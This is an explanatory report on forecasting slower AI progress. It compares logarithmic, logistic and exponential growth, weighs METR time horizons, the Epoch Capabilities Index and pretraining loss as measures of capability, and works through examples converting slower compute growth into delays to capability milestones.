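# Slower AI progress: forecasting the effects of government caution, resource limits and divided governance

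## What slower, logarithmic growth means

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind chatbots and automated coding tools, have grown more capable every year for over a decade, largely because developers have used more computation and found better ways of using it. In a slowdown, frontier models, the most capable at a given time, would improve more slowly than before. "Logarithmic growth" is a common name for one kind of slowdown, in which capability keeps rising but by less each year. This could happen in three main ways. Governments or companies could hold back on purpose. Further investment could bring less improvement than it used to, or developers could run out of chips, electricity or money. Countries could also stop sharing the hardware, methods and models on which progress in each of them partly depends.

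Any slowdown would start from a rapid pace of progress. The newest full set of measurements is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a late-November report on public models from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. Earlier that month, METR had examined one leading developer, Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check that figure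 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### From money to capability

AI progress depends on a chain of inputs. Money buys chips and the buildings and electricity needed to run them. The chips supply compute, which means both the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI models and the hardware that does it. Developers use some of this compute to serve customers and some, called R&D compute, to run experiments and train new models. Experiments lead to algorithmic progress, which means methods that reach the same capability with less compute. The next model's capability depends on both compute and algorithms.

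Better algorithms can substitute for extra hardware, so researchers combine the two in a single quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method needs only a third as much compute as the old one, a training run of the same size provides three times as much effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast each factor grows. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by a little over 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Each factor is uncertain (hardware perhaps least), and the errors compound.

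Estimates of capability from effective compute rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs to link a model's error to its compute, data and size. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is an observed regularity and may fail at scales nobody has yet tried. A lower error is also not always worth its price. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

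Deliberate restraint, or pacing, mainly reduces R&D compute. A developer with plenty of chips trains smaller models or runs fewer experiments than it could, either by choice or because a government requires it. Shortages of money, chips or power act at the start of the chain. Diminishing returns act at the other end, where the same increase in R&D compute improves algorithms or capability by less. Divided governance can weaken the chain in more than one place. Export controls keep chips from some countries, while secrecy and incompatible rules slow diffusion, the spread of methods and models from the leading developer or country to those behind. Bengio and colleagues list export controls on advanced chips and diverging regulation among the possible barriers to AI development.

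Cutting one input to AI research does not necessarily slow progress in proportion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that the pace of capability growth rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research. Under that assumption, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and a government that removed three quarters of the compute would only halve the pace. A different exponent would give a different result. Capable models also now help with the research that produces their successors. Genewein and colleagues point out that this feedback loop could make growth rates themselves rise, which would work against any of the causes of a slowdown.

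### Four kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period (1, 10, 100, 1,000), while linear growth adds the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4). In logarithmic growth, the quantity follows a + b·log(t), where t is elapsed time, so it gains the same amount each time t doubles. It grows as much between years 1 and 2 as between years 2 and 4, or between years 4 and 8. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where L is the final value, r sets the steepness and m is the midpoint. Growth is almost exponential at first, is fastest at the midpoint, when the quantity reaches half of L, and then slows as the quantity approaches L.

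Logarithmic growth has no ceiling and logistic growth does, which is the most important difference for a forecast. A logarithmic curve eventually passes every level, although each equal gain takes longer than the last, while a logistic curve never rises above its ceiling, L. A few years of shrinking gains will often fit both curves, and the early part of a logistic curve is just as hard to tell from an exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to data that METR had read as exponential, and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. They meant this to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, since the same data can fit either an exponential or a logistic curve, and did not offer it as a forecast of their own.

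### The capability index and a worked example

Whether progress counts as exponential, linear or logarithmic also depends on what one plots. Scores on a single benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, are a poor choice because they cannot exceed 100%, so they level off even when the underlying ability keeps growing steadily. A capability index avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model scores 50% where the two are equal and follows an S-shaped curve on either side. It then finds the values that best fit the results. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*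 puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 on this index and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150.

Ho and colleagues model the index as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute, and treat better algorithms as raising the whole line. With both effects folded into effective compute, the relation is

capability index = a + b · log₁₀(effective compute)

where a fixes the starting point and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. Suppose first that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Its logarithm then goes up by one each year, and the index gains b every year. An exponential input has produced a linear output. Now suppose that effective compute grows only by a fixed amount a year, so that it runs 1, 2, 3 and so on. From the first year to the second the index gains 0.30b, because log₁₀(2/1) is 0.30. The next year brings 0.18b, and the step from the ninth year to the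 tenth brings 0.05b. This is logarithmic growth in the strict sense. Nine years on this path yield the single b that one year yielded before, and the next b takes another ninety.

Only a severe slowdown would produce such a curve. If effective compute grew threefold a year instead of tenfold, the index would still rise in a straight line, though more slowly, by 0.48b a year. The line would also stay straight if training runs stopped growing but algorithms kept improving by a constant factor each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models have gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that algorithmic progress alone, at constant training compute, could still add about 0.3 a year. The second estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 because it depends on how strongly compute raised the index in only three families of models. It may also be too high if chips are scarce, since algorithmic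 research needs compute for experiments. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

### How the unit changes the label

That last work introduced another measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to predict each model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

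Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a fixed exponent. They checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which compute varies but the algorithms stay the same. The relation was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top, and they do not regard the test as decisive. Ho and colleagues' work also supports such a relation. They found that time horizon rises exponentially with their index, and combining their two formulas gives an exponent of about 0.62. A tenfold rise in effective compute would then lengthen the time horizon a little more than fourfold.

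The table applies both relations to the two paths in the worked example. Index figures are gains since year 1, and time horizons are multiples of the year 1 value.

| Year | Effective compute, growing tenfold | Index gain | Effective compute, growing by a fixed amount | Index gain | Time horizon on the slower path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | b | 2 | 0.30b | 1.5 |
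| 3 | 100 | 2b | 3 | 0.48b | 2.0 |
| 9 | 100 million | 8b | 9 | 0.95b | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 9b | 10 | b | 4.2 |

On the slower path, the index grows logarithmically while the time horizon grows as a power of time. Over the decade, yearly gains in the time horizon fall by about half, while yearly gains in the index fall to less than a sixth of their initial size. If the exponent were above one, the time horizon would gain more each year even as the index flattened. Two analysts using different measures could therefore disagree about whether progress was slowing in the same models, and neither would be mistaken.

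Fast progress already looks different depending on how it is measured. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, treat task length as capability itself, and conclude from a doubling time of seven months that AI systems become over three times more capable each year. On a capability index, the same improvement is a straight line. Human working time is not obviously the better unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Measures can also diverge. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in December 2026 METR offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text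 had broken their trend while two capability indices had not.

The horizontal axis also causes confusion. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This relates intelligence to resources, not time, so it implies steady yearly gains as long as resources grow exponentially. Many writers use "logarithmic" loosely for any path of shrinking gains, including paths that end at a ceiling. Judging a forecast of logarithmic growth therefore requires knowing what is on both axes and whether the forecaster expects progress to stop.

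### Delay, slowdown factor and plateau

A delay is how much later a given capability arrives than it otherwise would. If developers stopped for one year and then resumed at the old pace, every later capability would arrive exactly one year late. A slowdown factor is how many times longer it takes to get from one capability level to another. It applies for as long as its cause lasts, so the delay keeps growing. With a factor of two, a capability that was three years away arrives in six years, and one that was ten years away arrives in twenty.

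In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon, a slowdown factor of two. They also ran the model with OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, it takes until 2033 instead of 2029 for AI to reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a human a month, a delay of four years. The delay is seven years for 80% reliability, because models reach that level later, mostly during the slow period.

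If capability plateaus, it stops rising, so higher levels are never reached rather than just delayed. Bengio and colleagues relay an OECD scenario of this kind. Its historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

Strictly logarithmic growth never reaches a plateau, but its slowdown factor changes as capability rises. In the worked example, the factor is nine for the first gain of b and ninety for the second. A forecaster who describes such a path with one factor therefore has to state the two capability levels between which it holds.

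## Choosing a measure and checking whether progress has slowed

Progress across the same models can appear to slow on one scale and speed up on another, so a forecaster has to pick a measure before looking for a slowdown. The three in serious use at the end of 2026 are METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Training compute is no longer a good proxy for any of them. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of figures Anthropic's leaders made public in December. Most of the improvement came from better algorithms.

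### Time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, METR runs each model six times on every task in a standard set, mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks. Skilled professionals do many of the same tasks while being timed, but they lack the background an employee on the project would have. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

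A model can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizon mostly leaves out work that a computer cannot score. METR included some in its November 2026 update, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's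 internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam acknowledges that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would hold down an 80% horizon however good the model was.

The measure fails near the top of its range because METR runs out of tasks that the best models cannot do. Only 31 tasks in the January set take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with this set. The November update adds much longer tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. Naam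 puts the frontier at 26.7 hours for 80% success on 1 September 2026 by extrapolating from the capability index, not by testing a model.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute.

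### The capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so new results can change the scores of old models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between two models. Downloading the whole series each time is therefore better than adding new scores to an old list.

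GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Fable 5.1 scored 164 or 166 a year later, so the frontier gained 14 to 16 points. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

An average over many benchmarks can hide a stall in one field. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 reaches 167. The index is also weak evidence of whether a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leading models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

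The index has no maximum, but it can no longer rank the best models once they score near 100% on all its benchmarks. On its S-shaped curve, moving from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as moving from 50% to 67%, yet a difference of one percentage point can easily come from luck or a faulty question. Epoch AI can fix this only by adding harder benchmarks, and sound ones are difficult to find. Epoch AI judged three of the four benchmarks it graded in October to be flawed.

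### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss needs no test questions. Developers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability that the model gives to each successive token, meaning a word or part of a word. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they then average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

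Leading developers long kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss curve. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Loss could therefore, he argues, serve as a shared measure and a basis for common limits. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. By the formula above, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%.

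Nearly all of the recent fall in pretraining loss came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives a loss curve starting with Claude 1, at 0.313 in March 2023. Loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and was unchanged in February 2025. It then reached 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year in the first two years and 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic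 の研究* (2026) notes. In proportional terms, the two companies' slopes for 2026 are close, at roughly 17% a year.

The exact shape of OpenAI's curve may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and Anthropic recorded a steeper fall in the same year on different data, which makes an artefact less likely. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, since a plot against time cannot separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger training runs.

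Loss has a floor above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Near that floor, loss would flatten even if models were still becoming more useful, and a forecaster who does not know where the floor is cannot tell this flattening from a real slowdown.

### When loss and capability diverge

A more immediate problem is that developers measure loss before RL, so the loss figure excludes everything RL adds. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the capability index. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 reported.

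| Model | Pretraining loss | Index, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

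GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7 all have the same loss, but scores rise by 10 points across them.

A forecaster who looked only at loss could have been badly misled into thinking OpenAI had reached a plateau. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years, but the best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss fell about 4 to 10 times faster than before, depending on the fit, while the index did not speed up nearly as much, so no fixed rate converts one measure into the other.

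From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's version of the index rises by 34 points and Epoch AI's by 22 to 24. A forecaster who continued Epoch AI's series with Anthropic's scores would therefore overstate growth by about 10 points. Anthropic also tests its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the table does not compare the companies on equal terms.

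Epoch AI's index is the best of the three as the main measure for judging a slowdown. It includes the effects of RL, covers several fields and has public values for most important models. Loss is better as an early signal, because developers know it before the rest of training begins. Time horizon is easiest to relate to human work, but it is currently weakest for frontier models.

### Why a logistic curve looks exponential for so long

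Suppose that time horizon follows a logistic curve with ceiling L. Its proportional growth rate is then

(1/y) · dy/dt = r(1 − y/L)

where y is the current horizon and r is the rate at the start. When y reaches a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth. With an initial doubling time of 131 days, the doubling time at that point is 146 days. METR's 95% interval for the same quantity runs from 107 to 161 days, and its previous task set gave 165. Noise in the data is therefore larger than the effect.

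But fast growth would already be near its end. From a tenth of the ceiling, this curve takes about 14 more months to reach the midpoint, where the doubling time is 262 days and the horizon is half of what the original exponential predicted. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, which includes twice the estimate. With similar uncertainty, one model's score at the midpoint could not rule out the exponential, but scores from several models in a row could.

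### The dispute over METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published a logistic curve fitted to METR's horizon estimates for 15 frontier models, with its midpoint at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. They minimised the error in the horizon itself, which gives most weight to the longest horizons, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon.

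They also proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would do so on 6 June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered logistic curves can look exponential while new curves keep starting, then flattens after the last one. On this account, extrapolating METR's trend meant assuming that breakthroughs would keep arriving.

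METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no evidence of slowing. It also says that when data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues partly agree, saying that data alone cannot rule out either path and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

Later models show that the single curve's midpoint was not in June 2025. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so a June midpoint implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out a few months after the last model in the fit, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above that. The newer task set raised some scores, including GPT-5's by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same amount gives only 5.2 hours,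 which is still below Opus 4.6's interval.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss. Its flat base curve matches OpenAI's loss, which barely moved through GPT-5.2. Loss then fell sharply during 2026, either because the plateau was never real or because a new curve had started. The reasoning curve is hard to test yet. Growth is fastest in absolute terms around the midpoint, so a slowdown that began in June 2026 would hardly be visible by December. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points on its index between August and November, which shows no sign of a slowdown. METR's reading of the trend has held up better so far, but METR also warns that estimates of the ceiling are unreliable, so the data cannot show that the ceiling is far away.

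### How to test for a bend

The simplest test compares growth in two periods, but its result depends on which model starts the first period. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the index rose at a rate of 18 points a year. Starting instead from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out a month earlier and scored 132, gives 15 points a year. The index rose 14 to 16 points over the following year, so growth slowed noticeably from the first rate but not from the second. The index therefore shows no detectable change in the rate of growth.

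A large slowdown would be easier to detect. If growth halved to 7 or 8 points a year, the frontier would be 7 or 8 points below trend after a year. The interval for a leading model such as Gemini 3 Pro extends about 3 points either side of its score, so a year should be enough to detect the change. A 10% slowdown would take more than two years to detect. If the growth rate of the time horizon halved, the horizon would rise 2.6-fold in a year instead of nearly sevenfold, which METR could detect if its tasks were long enough.

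Cotra, Denain and Cunningham use a more systematic method. They fit two straight lines joined at a date determined by the data, then compare the slopes. Anyone using this method on a suspected slowdown should drop each model in turn and refit, because a bend that depends on one model is weak evidence. Fitting each developer separately also helps. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, did this for the index after METR's report on Anthropic. Progress sped up about twofold at OpenAI in 2024, and at Anthropic only in late 2025. Each developer had one acceleration, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic later, and not from AI's help with research. If so, a further acceleration should not be expected by default, and steady growth at the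 new rate would not count as a slowdown.

A forecast written down before the results arrive is the test least likely to mislead. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By 5 March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative. To test for a slowdown in the same way, a forecaster can state in advance the measure, the test conditions and the range expected on the old trend, and count progress as slower only if several new models fall below that range. Agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score. Loss provides a more independent check.

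### False signs of a slowdown

Saturated benchmarks are the most common reason that AI progress appears to slow when it hasn't. Uncertainty above METR's 16-hour limit could also make real growth look erratic or flat. Errors in a benchmark can put the highest achievable score well below 100%. If scores stop rising on old benchmarks but keep rising on new, harder ones, the apparent slowdown is due to the old tests.

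Public scores also omit models that developers have not released. Anthropic had three such models between August and November 2026, and the best was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's index. At the average pace of Anthropic's releases from early 2025 to August 2026, that lead equals three to four months of progress. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for that long but kept developing them, outsiders would see a plateau. Gaps in testing can also hide progress. When METR last updated its time-horizon page, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

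Changing the test setup can raise or lower scores. When METR ran the same tasks on different software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Expanding the task set cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. That revision made the trend steeper, but another could just as easily flatten it. Rerunning old models under the new conditions corrects for this, but METR could do so for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

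Developers could make improvement in loss appear to slow if regulators or agreements came to depend on this measure. Kaplan warns that a company could make its loss look worse by changing how it winds down training or formats the test text, with little harm to the finished model. Customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing commercially.

### False signs of continued growth

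Scores can rise because developers or testers use more computation on each task. Many of the leading entries in Epoch AI's list are models at high reasoning settings, such as GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" and Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000 tokens of thinking. METR limits tokens and time but also checks that each model's token budget was sufficient, so the budget may grow from one generation to the next. If a model needs ten times as much computation per task to beat its predecessor, part of its lead comes from the larger budget and will stop growing when the budget does. Comparing models at equal computation per task would reveal this.

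Selective reporting is harder to correct. Companies choose which internal results to publish. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to withhold information that could help other developers. That reason is plausible, but readers still can't see the redacted parts. Every chart of record scores has a milder selection problem. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, and luck tends to inflate the record more as developers release more models. A trend fitted to all the strong models from each period, or to one developer's main line of models, is less affected than one fitted only to the records.

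## Turning slower inputs into a delay

A forecast that compute will grow more slowly leaves open how much later a given capability would arrive. The calculation is the same whether a government caps compute, investors stop paying for it or an export ban keeps chips out of a country. If the capability would otherwise have arrived in M months, and a slowdown factor N applies from today, then

delay = (N − 1) · M

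M comes from the trend in the forecaster's chosen measure. N requires a model of how compute turns into capability, and the available models differ mainly on whether compute or labour limits AI research.

### How time horizon depends on compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues built the simplest usable model. They assume that some function F turns effective compute into time horizon:

H = F(A · C)

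Here H is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. For research itself they borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how economies produce ideas, with experimental compute as the only input:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · X^λ

X is the compute that goes into experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithms:

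g_A = k · X^λ / A^β

As algorithms improve, the bottom of the fraction rises, so the same experiments bring a smaller percentage gain. Growth can hold steady only if the top rises equally fast. X^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of X, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, so in the long run

g_A = (λ/β) · g_X

The last step goes from effective compute back to time horizon. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, whether it comes from hardware or from algorithms. If training and experiments also take constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate, g_R, and

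g_H = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_R

The factors multiplying g_R are all constant, so halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon and doubles its doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values give a multiplier of about 0.89, so the horizon should grow nearly as fast as compute. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 fits this, with almost the same slope for both on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can also find the multiplier without the separate parameters by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, then multiply it by expected compute growth to forecast horizon growth.

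Growth in training compute slows immediately, but algorithmic progress slows gradually because it still benefits from earlier research. It approaches its new rate with a half-life of some months, so the simple rule slightly overstates the delay over a year or two.

### Testing the relation

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and found a roughly straight line. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores, which gave them 30 data points in all. They fitted one slope to all the data but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels.

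The levelling off at the top may be because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger ones had less text relative to their size. Developers of the models in METR's sample have probably kept that ratio closer to constant. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

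Some of the bend remained. A curve with diminishing returns fits only slightly better, raising R² to 0.972, but it lengthens the forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Under that curve, each step up in capability needs more compute than the last, so slower compute growth causes a longer delay. If returns do diminish, the delays from the straight-line model are too short. Data from two model families aren't enough to tell which version is right, and neither family includes the heavy reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2024.

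The same framework estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the data provide little evidence about how much progress would continue without more compute.

### The published forecasts and newer data

Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast follows OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, then holds compute growth at its 2029–2030 rate. This delays the point at which AI can do one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80%. The slowdown that starts in about 2028 could come from data centres taking ever longer to plan and build, a limit described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

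Those dates assume a doubling time of seven months, but METR (2026) has since measured 131 days for models released from 2023 onwards. Suppose the frontier passed 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added its warning about longer measurements. Doubling every four months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. The first date is before OpenAI's projected slowdown and the second is soon after it starts. On the same compute path, faster progress would therefore remove the four-year delay to one-month tasks, and the slowdown would instead delay capabilities beyond them.

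### A worked example

Suppose instead that compute growth halves immediately. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. At four months each, that is 13.5 months. With compute growth halved, each doubling takes eight months and the full increase takes 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months.

The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The last row starts from Naam's extrapolated figure for September 2026, which is for 80% success.

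| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours | Months with compute growth halved | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 16 hours | 131 days | 14.6 | 29 | 14.6 |
| 16 hours | 89 days | 9.9 | 20 | 9.9 |
| 26.7 hours | 4 months | 10.6 | 21 | 10.6 |

Faster progress shortens the delay because a slowdown then has less remaining time to stretch. A later slowdown also shortens it. If compute growth halves only after a year, the horizon has already doubled three times, and the last 0.4 of a doubling takes three months instead of one and a half. The delay is then about six weeks, compared with more than a year if compute growth halves immediately.

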